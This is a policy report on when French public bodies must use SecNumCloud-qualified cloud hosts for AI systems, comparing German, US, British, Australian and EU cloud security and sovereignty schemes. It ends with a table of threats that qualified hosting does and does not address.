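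That threshold excludes nearly all communes. Griseti (2026), in *Amendement n° CL2*, counted about 300 of that size out of 35,497 and tried unsuccessfully to remove the limit. The exclusion is easier to defend than it first appears, because a village with a part-time secretary can't run a cloud procurement that includes a legal analysis of foreign ownership. But a small commune's data is still exposed to hackers and foreign courts, and its social-services files are just as private as a large one's.

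The Assembly's law committee amended the bill in February 2026. It added more joint bodies, limited exemptions to 18 months and gave authorities a clearer right to end existing contracts. It also widened "particular sensitivity" to include data that local authorities need for their essential tasks, such as risk prevention and crisis management. Brulebois (2026), in *Amendement n° 11*, objected that this definition was vague and asked for a decree, issued after an opinion from the CNIL, to specify the data. Duby-Muller, Boucard and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° 20*, wanted a later start date.

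Deputies tabled those amendments on 21 and 22 March 2026, for debate in the full Assembly. Until the bill becomes law, local authorities have only ANSSI's advice. A town that signs a four-year hosting contract now should include a right to leave early in case the law changes.

### Three AI systems, three answers

An organisation can work out its own position by asking these questions in order:

1. Will a private cloud provider store or process any of the data?
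2. Is the organisation one of the bodies that article 31 covers?
3. Does any of the data in the system meet both conditions for particular sensitivity?

If all three answers are yes, the organisation must use a qualified host, unless the project is old enough for an exemption and has one. If any answer is no, article 31 doesn't apply. The organisation should then look at R14 and check for special rules on health data or *Diffusion Restreinte* information.

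#### A ministry's assistant over citizens' files: required

Suppose a ministry wants an AI assistant that searches the files of people who have asked for emergency housing after domestic violence. The files contain their new addresses and medical certificates. The ministry plans to rent GPUs and storage from a cloud company.

The ministry is a state administration, so article 31 covers it. The law protects the files as private and medical information. A violent former partner could use a leaked address to find someone, which is a clear risk to life. The ministry must therefore use a qualified service. It can't ask for an exemption, because it is starting the project now.

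The duty covers every outside cloud service that processes the files. If the ministry kept its document database with a qualified host but sent the retrieved passages to a model on another company's servers, that company would read the addresses too and would need a qualified service. The same applies to a company that stores the logs. The ministry could avoid the duty by running everything on its own machines, but only if it has the staff to protect them at least as well.

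If the files concerned lost fishing permits, a qualified host would probably be advisable under R14 but not compulsory. The files would still contain personal data, but it's hard to see how a leak would threaten health or public order.

#### A town's public chatbot: advised, but only weakly

A town of 20,000 people wants a chatbot that answers questions about bin collections and school meals, using pages already on its website. The town plans to host it in a public cloud.

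Article 31 doesn't cover towns, and the current bill would not cover one this small. R14 still recommends a qualified host, because anyone can use the chatbot and the town can't trust every user. This is the weakest case for R14, because the ownership rules protect very little when an American warrant would only obtain documents like the bin calendar. The technical separation between customers is more useful, but an ordinary cloud provider can also offer good separation, probably for less money.

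The town should spend the difference on the protections for public services in R13 and R33. It should also delete conversations quickly, because residents will sometimes volunteer details about debts or illness.

The answer would change if the town later let the chatbot look up residents' social benefits, because the data would then be sensitive and R14 would fully apply. If the town also had 45,000 people and the bill had passed, a qualified host could become compulsory.

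#### A private firm's contract search: depends on the contracts

If a company wants to use a RAG assistant in a public cloud to search its contracts, no law requires a qualified host, because article 31 doesn't apply to private companies acting on their own behalf. R14 advises using one if the contracts are sensitive, and the company has to decide whether they are.

ANSSI's *Données et traitements sensibles* (2025) offers a method in which a company rates the possible impact of a data breach on a four-level scale. Data is not sensitive if the impact could only be minor, sensitive if it could be significant or serious, and very sensitive if it could be critical. Everyone in the company should use the same scale, because departments such as legal and sales may otherwise judge the same data differently.

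A furniture dealer whose contracts contain prices and delivery dates would probably stop at the first or second level. At the first level, R14 gives no reason to pay for a qualified host as long as only the dealer's own staff use the tool and the business doesn't depend on it. But following R14 is worth the extra cost for an engineering company that competes with American rivals for export contracts. Its files could reveal bids, technical designs and customers' weaknesses, and a foreign intelligence service might well want them.

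Either company could still face the duty indirectly. If it handled a ministry's particularly sensitive data under contract and stored it in a private cloud, the ministry would have to make sure the host met article 31. The company should either keep that data out of its general contract search or accept the ministry's hosting requirements for the whole system.

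## What do Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia ask of cloud hosts?

ANSSI decides whether a cloud service qualifies for SecNumCloud, and French buyers can rely on that decision without reading the audit. Other countries assess services differently. In Germany, auditors write a report using the BSI's criteria. In the United States, a federal programme authorises services for all agencies to use. British buyers weigh the evidence themselves, and Australian agencies decide after reading an independent assessor's report. None of these four assessments sets fixed limits on foreign shareholders, as SecNumCloud does at 24% and 39%.

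### Germany: an auditor's report

The BSI's Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5) sets minimum security requirements for cloud services. Auditors, not the agency, apply the criteria, as the preface to BSI's *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing C5:2020* (2020) explains, and the result is an attestation rather than a state approval.

There are two types of attestation. For Type 1, the auditor checks whether the provider's controls are suitably designed on a given date. For Type 2, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, typically six or twelve months. Suppose a provider has a rule to close the accounts of departing staff within a day. The auditor would read the rule for Type 1, and for Type 2 would also check when the accounts of some former staff were closed.

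The report also lists any faults the auditor found. Two services with attestations can therefore differ a lot, and a buyer who doesn't read the report may miss an important fault.

The current version, C5:2026, has 168 criteria in 17 domains, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026). The BSI published it on 7 April 2026 and added criteria on containers, separation between clients, component inventories and encryption that should resist quantum computers. The new version applies to audits that begin on or after 1 June 2027, so buyers will keep seeing reports based on the 2020 version for some time.

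C5 addresses foreign law by requiring providers and their parent companies to disclose which law they are subject to and where customers' data is, according to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*, so an American company can pass by answering truthfully. The article also notes that the audit is extensive and expensive, which favours established companies.

The BSI has a separate catalogue for AI, AIC4, from 2021. It adds criteria on subjects including robustness, data quality, explainability and bias, and covers an AI service from development to operation (BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*). AIC4 predates the spread of chatbots and agents, so it probably covers prompt injection less thoroughly than the newer guides do.

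### When German law requires C5

C5 is voluntary in general, but German law makes it a condition for much health data. Section 393 of the fifth book of the Social Code applies to hospitals, doctors and others who treat patients under statutory health insurance, to the insurers, and to their contractors. They may process health data in a cloud only under these conditions, which BVMed's *C5-Testat / § 393 SGB V Cloud-Einsatz im Gesundheitswesen* (2026), a guide from the medical technology association, sets out:

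- The cloud service has a C5 Type 2 attestation.
- Storage and access take place only in Germany, elsewhere in the EU or European Economic Area, or in a country whose data protection the European Commission has found adequate.
- The body that processes the data has an establishment in Germany.
- Appropriate security measures are in place.

The customer must also carry out the controls that the auditor's report assigns to customers.

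For example, a hospital might want an AI assistant to draft discharge letters. A start-up supplies the application, which runs on a large company's cloud and sends patients' records to a model hosted by a third company. The cloud platform's attestation doesn't cover the application, so the application needs its own. By the same logic, the model service needs one too. If the hospital ran everything on its own local servers, section 393 would usually not apply.

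Germany's location rule for health data, unlike France's, allows storage in the United States if the company has certified itself under the EU–US data privacy framework, as the big American providers had by October 2025. But a support engineer in India may not open German patients' records, even under the EU's standard contract clauses, whereas the French rules could allow this access under those clauses.

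Providers without a C5 attestation have some time to get one. The *Verordnung über gleichwertige Sicherheitsnachweise zum C5-Standard für Cloud-Computing-Dienste im Gesundheitswesen* (2025), published in Germany's official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, temporarily accepts three substitutes, including ISO 27001. The provider must document where the substitute falls short of C5 and plan to close those gaps within 12 months, obtain a Type 1 attestation within 18 months and obtain a Type 2 within 24. A start-up can therefore enter the market before its first C5 audit, but a hospital that buys from it risks the plan failing.

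BDPK (2026), the association of private hospitals, complains that authorities and companies interpret section 393 very differently, and that nobody has defined the "body that processes the data". It wants broader permission to use countries outside the EU, partly because the language models that hospitals need mostly come from American companies. The hospitals have an interest in looser rules, but the missing definition is a real defect, since a hospital can't check for a German establishment without knowing whose establishment counts. BVMed's *Stellungnahme Gesetz für Daten und digitale Innovation im Gesundheitswesen (GeDIG)* objects that Germany's new digital health bill keeps this special national route.

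### Germany's autonomy criteria

On 27 April 2026 the BSI published a second catalogue, *Criteria Enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy* (C3A), for questions that C5 barely addresses, such as what would happen if a foreign government ordered a provider to stop serving Germany. C3A assumes that a service meets C5:2026 and adds criteria in six areas: strategy, law, data, operations, supply chain and technology.

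Customers choose the criteria that suit their risks. C3A is not binding in itself, but a law or a tender can make it so, as the BSI's vice-president Thomas Caspers explains in heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign*. Some of the criteria are very specific:

- **Disconnection.** The service must keep running securely when the operator cuts its network connections outside the EU. The operator must test this at least once a year.
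- **Staff.** Everyone with physical or logical access to the provider's operating resources must be an EU citizen living in the EU. Under a stricter option, they must live in Germany.
- **Keys.** Customers of infrastructure and platform services can keep their encryption keys outside the provider's system, or use an equivalent mechanism. An additional criterion extends this to finished software (arc42's *C3A*).
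- **War.** In a state of defence under the German constitution, the provider must be able to hand over operations to the federal authorities, including staff and materials.

The disconnection test is perhaps the best idea in the catalogue, because an auditor can see whether the service kept running. But a cloud that runs through a day of disconnection may still have problems after six months without security updates, and Caspers doubts that services built on American technology could run fully decoupled for years.

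#### Does C3A protect against American law?

CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, argues in heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework* that C3A doesn't rule out exposure to American law. C3A requires the main provider to be under European control, but a subcontractor only needs its registered main branch in Germany or the EU. A European company could therefore resell computing power from the EU subsidiary of an American group. The American parent could still be subject to the CLOUD Act, and the provider would only have to analyse that risk once a year, with no duty to remove it.

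Under SecNumCloud, such a supplier must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data. If CISPE has read C3A correctly, a German service could meet the C3A criteria even if its supplier had such means, as long as the provider had documented the risk.

Two of CISPE's other objections are weaker. It says C3A leaves account data and technical data unprotected, but arc42's summary shows that the location criteria cover customer data, account data, derived data and provider data separately. It also criticises C3A for lacking rules on moving to another provider, but the BSI put those in C5:2026, which every C3A service also has to meet.

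CISPE also finds parts of C3A too strict. Providers must keep a daily copy of the source code in the EU and be able to build and patch the software themselves, which would help if an American supplier stopped sending security fixes. But CISPE argues that no medium-sized European company could persuade a global software group to hand over its code, so the rule favours large projects such as Delos, the cloud that SAP runs with Microsoft's technology. CISPE is probably right, but the BSI would have to weaken a useful safeguard to fix the problem.

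The BSI's position comes from remarks by Luise Kranich, its head of technology strategy, rather than from a direct reply. Kranich said that sovereignty doesn't mean isolation, that complete self-sufficiency is neither possible nor desired, and that C3A should make dependencies controllable. The agency had shown the draft to American companies to test how strict it was: "If they say: 'You can do that,' then we are not strict enough."

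This is a fair defence of allowing American technology, but it doesn't address the concern about subcontractors. A buyer who worries about American warrants should require in the tender that no subcontractor under foreign control can read the data. C3A allows this because customers choose their own criteria.

Both sides of the dispute have commercial interests. Many of CISPE's members compete with the American companies that stricter rules would exclude. In *Assessing Cloud Sovereignty*, Bitkom, a German industry association whose members include almost all the global technology companies, calls for criteria that vary by use and don't exclude capable providers.

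The size of the legal risk in practice is also uncertain. Mondaq's *Cloud usage and digital sovereignty*, written for Swiss authorities, reports that disclosures of foreign business customers' content to American law enforcement made up 0.008% of all requests at Microsoft, with no known case involving a public-sector customer as of April 2026. These figures come from companies' own reports and concern criminal investigations, so they are weak evidence of the risk to an official who might interest an intelligence agency. European ownership doesn't fully protect data either. A Canadian court ordered the Canadian subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company, to produce account data despite arguments that the data was outside Canada and beyond the subsidiary's reach, according to CMS's *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*.

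### United States: an authorisation that agencies share

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) saves US federal agencies from each having to assess the same cloud service. It is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. FedRAMP authorises services at Low, Moderate or High, depending on how much harm a breach could do. Federal policy requires agencies to use it for cloud services within its scope.

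Under the older route, a provider first had to find an agency willing to sponsor it. An independent assessor tested the service, the agency authorised it, and FedRAMP reviewed the file. FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that by mid-2024 this route had produced fewer than 350 authorised services in ten years, and that more than 75 others were waiting for review. FedRAMP (2025) later wrote that the process had also led companies to build separate government versions that were worse and more expensive than their commercial products. Separate versions would be a particular problem for AI, because a government copy that lags a year behind may contain a model that other customers have stopped using.

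The newer route, FedRAMP 20x, needs no sponsor. The provider demonstrates results against "key security indicators", using automated checks as far as possible, instead of describing every control in a long document. For example, a provider could run a daily script that lists any administrator account without multi-factor login. This gives fresher evidence than an annual sample, although the script finds only the problems it was written to detect. FedRAMP started with Low and used a second pilot phase to extend the method to Moderate. FedRAMP (2025) praised Confluent, a participant in that phase, for putting "engineering over compliance".

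#### A faster queue for AI

In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that FedRAMP would prioritize conversational AI services for routine use by federal workers. To get priority, a service must be a business-grade product, be in demand within the government, be on GSA's purchasing schedule and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of qualifying. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP AI Prioritization* (2026), a vendor's guide from May, still describes a path that takes about 60 days after acceptance and includes direct access to FedRAMP's director.

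The first applicants took longer than planned. FedRAMP put ChatGPT Enterprise on its priority list with a Low authorisation planned for early November 2025. At the end of December, GSA still expected the first three authorisations under the AI priority, all at Low, in January 2026 (*AI in Action*, 2025). Even with that delay, this was far quicker than a SecNumCloud qualification.

Agencies can use more than three AI services, because some reach models through a larger cloud with its own authorisation. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for instance, gained approval at the High level in 2024. The same family of models may be available at Low in one product and High in another, so an agency has to check FedRAMP's marketplace for the exact product and level.

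The level matters more than the speed of assessment. Low is for information whose loss would do only limited harm. A federal employee could use a Low chatbot to shorten a public press release, but not to summarise medical files. The priority track gets AI services assessed sooner, without adding tests for the weaknesses of language models. Germany's AIC4 does add criteria, though it doesn't speed up audits.

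Under a 2022 law, US agencies should lean towards accepting an existing authorisation, but they may still ask for more if it doesn't meet their needs, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025). In September 2025, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, was still trying to get agencies to trust each other's work. If they don't, a cloud service authorised in 60 days may still be delayed by the next agency's review.

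FedRAMP has no equivalent of the French ownership limits. Foreign ownership is a less pressing concern for the US government because most of the large providers are American, and the laws that worry other governments are US laws.

### United Kingdom: the buyer decides

Britain's NCSC publishes 14 cloud security principles and leaves buyers to judge services against them, as it keeps no list of approved clouds. The principles cover much the same ground as the technical part of SecNumCloud, including separation between customers, staff checks, secure administration and logs. For each principle, the NCSC explains what a good service should achieve and how a provider could show it.

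Until 2014 the government accredited cloud services centrally for its G-Cloud marketplace. It then switched to having suppliers state how they meet the principles. The evidence behind these statements can vary widely. Suppose a council is comparing two hosts for a chatbot that handles housing applications, and both state that they separate customers from each other. One offers no evidence, while the other supplies a recent test in which outside experts tried and failed to get from one customer's account into another's. The council should rely only on the second host's statement.

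A small council may lack the security staff that a large department has to tell these answers apart, and it will probably accept a familiar brand or an ISO 27001 certificate whose scope it hasn't checked. Hundreds of public bodies may also repeat the same analysis, duplication that FedRAMP and SecNumCloud are meant to avoid.

Under the principles, buyers should find out where their data is and which countries' laws apply to it. The principles don't restrict who owns the host, so a council can accept an American one if it considers the risk tolerable. They also don't cover AI separately, so a buyer has to combine them with the government's AI code of practice, which covers the model and the application.

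### Australia: an assessor reports, the agency authorises

The Australian Signals Directorate endorses security specialists through its Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP). A cloud provider hires one to assess its service against the government's *Information Security Manual*, usually every two years. The assessor describes which controls work, which don't and what risks remain. An official at each agency that wants the service then reads the report and decides whether to authorise its use.

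There is therefore no such thing as an "IRAP-certified" cloud, although providers sometimes suggest otherwise in sales brochures. The Directorate used to certify cloud services itself, but it ended that scheme in 2020 and left the decision to agencies. The change opened the market to more providers. Two agencies can now also read the same report and reach different conclusions, sometimes for good reasons, such as when one plans to store public maps and the other tax records.

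Many providers ask for an assessment at the PROTECTED level. PROTECTED is the lowest of Australia's security classifications and covers information whose compromise could damage the national interest, organisations or individuals. Before uploading PROTECTED files to a service assessed at that level, an agency still has to authorise its own system, including how it has configured the service and who can log in.

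A second scheme, the Hosting Certification Framework, covers who owns and controls a provider and its supply chain. Agencies must use a certified host for PROTECTED data. At the higher of the two certification levels, the provider must let the government set conditions on ownership and control. American companies have reached that level, so the purpose is to manage foreign ownership rather than exclude it.

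AI services go through the same process as any other cloud service. In 2024, for example, assessors reviewed Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service at the PROTECTED level. An agency should check which models and features the report covers, because the provider may have added an agent or web search since the assessment.

### The five models side by side

| | Who assesses | Result | Who has to require it | Ownership and foreign law | AI services |
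|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, SecNumCloud | An assessment body, then ANSSI | State qualification | State bodies that outsource particularly sensitive data | Strict limits | No special route |
| Germany, C5 | An auditor | Attestation report | Health providers and insurers under section 393 | Disclosure in C5, optional criteria in C3A | Extra criteria in AIC4 |
| United States, FedRAMP | An independent assessor and FedRAMP | Authorisation at Low, Moderate or High | Federal agencies | No ownership limits | Priority for chatbots |
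| United Kingdom, NCSC principles | The buyer | The buyer's own judgement | Each buyer decides | The buyer weighs the risk | No special route |
| Australia, IRAP | A registered assessor | Report, then the agency's authorisation | Government agencies | Separate hosting certification | No special route |

How soon a cloud host can sign its first customer depends on how much it has to do beforehand. The British model is the quickest because nobody outside the deal has to approve anything. FedRAMP 20x comes next, and every later agency can reuse the result. A C5 Type 2 report can't be rushed because the auditor has to examine months of operation, and SecNumCloud takes the longest.

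The French model gives the strongest assurance against foreign law, but its advantage in technical security is smaller. An expert may learn more from a good C5 or IRAP report than from a qualification, because the report shows which controls failed. But many buyers, such as a ministry with no specialists to read a 200-page audit report, are safer choosing from the French model's list of approved services.

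France's approach leaves its buyers with a few dozen services at most, and American companies can take part only as suppliers to a European operator. German hospitals and British councils can use almost any large cloud, including the newest AI models, but they still face the legal risk that France has tried to remove. The British approach is good enough for the swimming-pool chatbot, where that risk hardly matters, but a database of undercover officers' addresses justifies the smaller French catalogue and the wait that comes with it.

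## How far has the European Union got towards a common cloud standard?

The European Union doesn't have a common cloud standard yet. A provider that wants public-sector customers in several member states has to deal with separate national schemes, such as SecNumCloud in France and C5 in Germany. Work on a shared certificate began with a 2019 law but stalled over whether the certificate's highest level should exclude providers subject to non-European law. The European Commission has since tried two other approaches, a scoring system for its own purchases and a new law on cloud services.

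| Instrument | Purpose | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| EUCS | One cybersecurity certificate for cloud services | First draft in 2020, no adoption by June 2026 |
| Cloud Sovereignty Framework | Scores for bids in EU cloud tenders | In use since October 2025 |
| Revision of the Cybersecurity Act | Rules on supply-chain risks | Still a proposal in June 2026 |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Four levels of sovereignty for public buyers | Still a proposal in November 2026 |

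### The certificate that stalled

The planned certificate is the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS). Its legal basis is the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, under which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, drafts certification schemes and the Commission adopts them. A committee of member states votes on each scheme and can block it (Eckhardt and Hoffmann, 2025, *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse*). A scheme can have up to three levels (basic, substantial and high), with stricter requirements or assessments at the higher ones.

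Certification is voluntary unless EU or national law makes it compulsory. The EU's NIS2 directive on network security lets member states require organisations in sectors such as energy, healthcare and public administration to use certified services, so a provider that couldn't reach the highest level might lose a large part of the market.

ENISA's first draft, from December 2020, only required providers to disclose where they kept data and which countries' laws applied. After a public consultation, the Commission asked that providers certified at the highest level store and process data only in the EU, have their headquarters in Europe and have mostly European owners, according to Bômont (2025), in *Technical is political*. The ownership condition was still looser than SecNumCloud's 39% limit on non-EU shareholders.

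France, Italy, Spain, Germany and many European cloud companies supported the condition. Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden signed a paper against it in July 2022, and American industry groups also opposed it.

The supporters' best argument, which also underlies SecNumCloud's ownership limits, was that a foreign court can order a provider to hand over data even if its data centres are in Europe and its technical security is good. The supporters had Chinese intelligence law in mind as well as the CLOUD Act.

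The opponents complained of protectionism and political criteria in a technical certificate, but their best argument was also about security. The Baltic and eastern European states face regular Russian cyberattacks and want the best defences they can buy now, which often come from American firms. For Estonia, a Russian intrusion is probably a bigger danger than an American warrant, and excluding American providers could make such an intrusion easier.

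Both arguments are sound, because they concern different threats. A compulsory top level would have made every country rank those threats the same way. Commercial interests also played a part. The Netherlands and Poland had agreements with large American providers, while many French companies had invested heavily in SecNumCloud.

France also had a legal reason to oppose an EUCS with no limits on foreign control. Under the Cybersecurity Act, a national certification scheme loses its effect once an EU scheme covers the same services, so such an EUCS could have displaced SecNumCloud and its ownership rules.

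ENISA's draft of May 2023 included requirements on data location and the primacy of European law. Twelve member states, led by the Netherlands, opposed the draft. In March 2024 ENISA removed the sovereignty requirements and left the matter to national regulators. Large European companies then objected that the market would stay fragmented and that providers might go "certification shopping" in the most lenient country. More than two years later, the Commission said only that work on the EUCS would resume.

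Governments' positions have since moved closer. Denmark, which had signed the paper against the condition, announced in June 2025 that it would start moving government systems from Microsoft to open-source software. In the Dutch parliament, members proposed that at least 30% of government systems should rely on Dutch or European clouds. One reason was a suspicion that Microsoft had suspended the email of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor in May 2025, although Microsoft's president denied cutting services to the court. Even a government that trusts the United States with its data may worry that the United States could cut off its services.

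### A score for the EU's own purchases

In October 2025 the Commission published its Cloud Sovereignty Framework together with a tender worth about €180 million for cloud services for EU institutions. The framework has eight objectives:

- **Strategy:** who owns and controls the provider.
- **Law:** how far foreign courts and authorities can reach it.
- **Data and AI:** who controls the data and the AI services that use it.
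- **Operations:** whether Europeans can run the service without outside help.
- **Supply chain:** where the hardware and software come from.
- **Technology:** how far the service depends on foreign or closed technology.
- **Security and compliance:** how well the provider protects the service and follows EU rules.
- **Environment:** how sustainable the service is.

The evidence can include details such as where a provider stores its encryption keys and where its processors come from, according to heise's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*. Assessors rate the degree of EU control on five levels, from 0 to 4, and the results feed into a weighted sovereignty score that helps decide who gets the contract.

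A weighted average can hide a weak point, as in the two invented bids below. For simplicity, the buyer turns each level into points and counts all eight objectives equally, which the Commission does not do.

| Objective | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 3 | 3 |
| Law | 0 | 3 |
| Data and AI | 4 | 3 |
| Operations | 4 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 3 |
| Technology | 3 | 3 |
| Security and compliance | 4 | 3 |
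| Environment | 4 | 3 |
| Total out of 32 | 25 (78%) | 24 (75%) |

Bid A wins, although it offers no protection against foreign law. This would be the wrong result for a buyer who wanted to host the addresses of undercover police officers, because good scores for energy use and daily operations do not stop a foreign warrant. If law counted double, bid B would win by 75% to 69%. The winner therefore depends on weights that the buyer chose before seeing any bids.

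A minimum level for each objective is a better solution. With a minimum of 2, the buyer would reject bid A whatever its total. Bitkom, the German industry association, notes that assessment schemes can combine minimum levels with weights. It also warns that vague criteria lead to subjective scores. A minimum would not fix that. If two assessors disagreed about whether a provider deserves a 1 or a 2 for law, they would then disagree about whether it can compete.

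heise raised a different worry, that established American providers might find the criteria easier to meet than small European companies do. The Commission replied that the parts on control and legal independence would favour European providers.

The Commission awarded the contracts in April 2026, and one of the winning bids used Google technology. That doesn't necessarily mean the framework failed, since ANSSI had already qualified S3NS, the Thales company that runs Google's software under French control. But two months later, the Commission wrote that the special versions of cloud services launched in response to sovereignty concerns "do not address the core sovereignty issues". If it applied that judgement to every service based on American software, it would have trouble defending its own purchase. It would be more consistent to judge each service by who operates it and whether the American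 supplier can access the data.

### What France and Germany now agree on

On 17 November 2025, the day before a Franco-German digital summit, ANSSI (2025) and the BSI published a joint statement on criteria for cloud sovereignty. Heise's *German-French Digital Summit* reports that the two agencies want to develop compatible criteria and compatible ways of checking them. They also want to tackle the risks of extraterritorial law together and expressed support for European providers and open-source technology.

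Compatible criteria would save providers money. For example, a French company that had passed a SecNumCloud audit could reuse much of the evidence in Germany. But the agencies promised to work together only "where possible", and their predecessors had already planned a joint "European Secure Cloud" label nine years earlier. The BSI's C3A criteria, which followed in April 2026, build on the Commission's framework but still differ somewhat from SecNumCloud, because customers can choose which criteria to apply.

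France and Germany went further in their *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* of 17 June 2026, which is not legally binding and does not cover defence or national security. It defines digital sovereignty through six dimensions: the ability to enforce one's own conditions, technological skill, economic value in Europe, data protection, the ability to change supplier, and resilient infrastructure.

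France and Germany each appear to have given something up. France accepted that a provider's top holding company could, under certain conditions, be headquartered in a "trusted international partner state", which SecNumCloud forbids. The paper also asks for transparency about ownership shares but sets no limit on them. Germany agreed to ask the Commission for the highest protection standards for the most sensitive data, including safeguards against non-EU extraterritorial law.

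The weakest part of the agreement is how it combines the six dimensions. France and Germany would let strengths in one dimension compensate for deficits in another, depending on the context, which is how bid A won. They also want stricter requirements where the risk is higher, so they may not intend this for the most sensitive data. They should have said so, because a company's research jobs in Europe don't protect medical records from a foreign court.

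### The Cloud and AI Development Act

Two weeks before the Franco-German paper, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which would settle many of these questions for public buyers. It would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises what each level requires.

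| Level | Main requirement | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | The provider's own assessment |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries | Independent audit |
| 3 | EU ownership, control and staff | Independent audit |
| 4 | Full control of the supply chain, with no interference from outside the EU | Independent audit |

The levels are cumulative, so a provider that fails one requirement at level 2 can't reach level 3. Under a weighted average, high scores on other requirements could make up for that failure.

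Each member state would have a year after the law took effect to work out which public activities help preserve public order, and whether those activities need level 2, 3 or 4. All other public bodies would have to use a level 1 service. A buyer could make an exception if no suitable service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if the cost would be disproportionate.

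In France, this would extend the hosting duty to many more organisations. Even the small town with the bin-collection chatbot, which has no such duty under French law, would need a level 1 host. The burden on the town would be small, because the provider would do the assessment and a public EU register would list qualifying services.

Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that each country would remain responsible for its own risk assessments. But the Commission would set the method, and it could impose a different level if it found a country's choice inappropriate. A government that put its police database at level 2 to save money might therefore have to move it to another level.

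#### Could American providers take part?

*The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the proposal does not exclude non-EU providers outright. If level 1 mostly requires data centres in the EU, the big American companies could probably meet it with those they already have.

Level 3 would be much harder for providers controlled from a non-EU country to reach. The Commission could open it to them only if that country met six conditions. Among other things, the country would need data protection that the EU has found adequate, and it would have to open its cloud market and public contracts to EU providers. It also could not have powers over providers that conflict with EU rules on access to non-personal data, or the power to make them disrupt a service.

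The United States would probably fail because of the CLOUD Act and the US government's power to impose sanctions. Friendly countries such as Japan or Britain would be better candidates, but even they might struggle, since most governments can order companies to enforce sanctions. The Commission would accept such orders only if they were legitimate under EU or national law. This approach still differs from SecNumCloud, whose ownership limits treat a Japanese shareholder the same as an American or Chinese one.

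*Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a European Parliament Research briefing for members, reports that several EU stakeholders support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. In their report *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Irion and Zuzanna Warso argue that it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to reduce reliance on a few foreign companies. Among other things, they object to the public-order test.

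Irion and Warso have the stronger case on market size. The Commission expects that most public services won't need the highest levels, and says that three non-EU companies control more than 70% of the European cloud market. A town that already uses one of them could usually keep using it. But a law can protect a small amount of very sensitive data without changing who dominates the market, and for that purpose levels 3 and 4 matter more than level 1.

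The proposal also has a gap concerning AI. It would count online access to an AI system as a cloud service, but not the system itself or its underlying model. A ministry could therefore use the levels to check who controls the servers behind its AI assistant, but not who trained the model or whether someone had tampered with it.

### What would happen to SecNumCloud?

None of this has changed SecNumCloud's legal position yet. The Cloud and AI Development Act needs the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council, according to the European Parliament's procedure file, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. On 18 November 2026, the Parliament's researchers still listed it as legislation in progress. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on lawmakers' efforts to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers.

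In 2025 the Commission considered using the revision of the Cybersecurity Act to end the dispute over the EUCS, by adding "non-technical risk factors" to certification. By June 2026 it had narrowed the revision's purpose. The revised Act would deal with risks in the hardware and software supply chain, the EUCS would cover technical security, and the Cloud and AI Development Act would handle foreign control. The Commission now says certification is not suited to sovereignty concerns that go beyond technical matters, which is close to what opponents of the EUCS condition argued in 2022.

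This division makes sense because elected politicians are better placed than a certification committee to decide how far to trust the United States. But it would put SecNumCloud under pressure from two directions.

If the Commission adopted the EUCS under the 2019 rules, the EU certificate would replace national certification of the same services. SecNumCloud's technical requirements, such as those on customer separation and logs, would be the most obvious candidates for replacement. The revised Cybersecurity Act could change those rules, so France can't be sure which SecNumCloud requirements it could keep.

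The Commission wants to "fully harmonise" the rules for cloud services through the Cloud and AI Development Act, and it says that national sovereignty schemes risk fragmenting the market. If the law passed as proposed, France would probably have to accept the EU levels in public tenders and could no longer insist on its own ownership limits. The French decree of April 2026 already partly allows for this by accepting equivalent EU certifications.

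ANSSI might keep its role, because each country could name an existing agency to recognise services. But only the country where a provider has its main establishment could recognise its services, and all the others would have to accept that decision. If another country's authority recognised a service too easily, the French authority could ask it to reconsider, and it would have to answer within two months. The French authority could not withdraw the recognition itself. This raises the "certification shopping" problem again, although independent audits, yearly reviews and a public register should reduce it.

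Any change will also take time, because member states would have a year for their first risk assessments and then up to 12 months to move a service that needed a higher level. A French ministry that has to choose a host for particularly sensitive data now should therefore use SecNumCloud, as the law requires. A contract of four years or more should also oblige the host to apply for the matching EU level once one exists.

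## What does a qualified cloud protect an AI system against?

A SecNumCloud qualification covers the machines that an AI system runs on, the people who administer them and the laws that apply to the host, but not what the model learned in training or what the assistant does with the text it reads.

| Threat | Effect of qualified hosting | What the customer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer of the same host | Reduces it | Ask for dedicated GPUs if the data justifies the cost |
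| The host's own staff | Reduces it | Choose a host it trusts, and encrypt backups with its own keys |
| A foreign legal order for data | Removes most of it | Read the host's assessment of the remaining risk |
| A foreign order to cut off the service | Removes most of it | Keep a way to work without the system |
| Loss of software updates | Keeps the service running for a while | Plan a move to other software |
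| A poisoned model | None | Check where the model came from |
| Prompt injection | None | Limit what the assistant can read and do |
| Wrongly set user rights | None | Check the employee's rights at every search |

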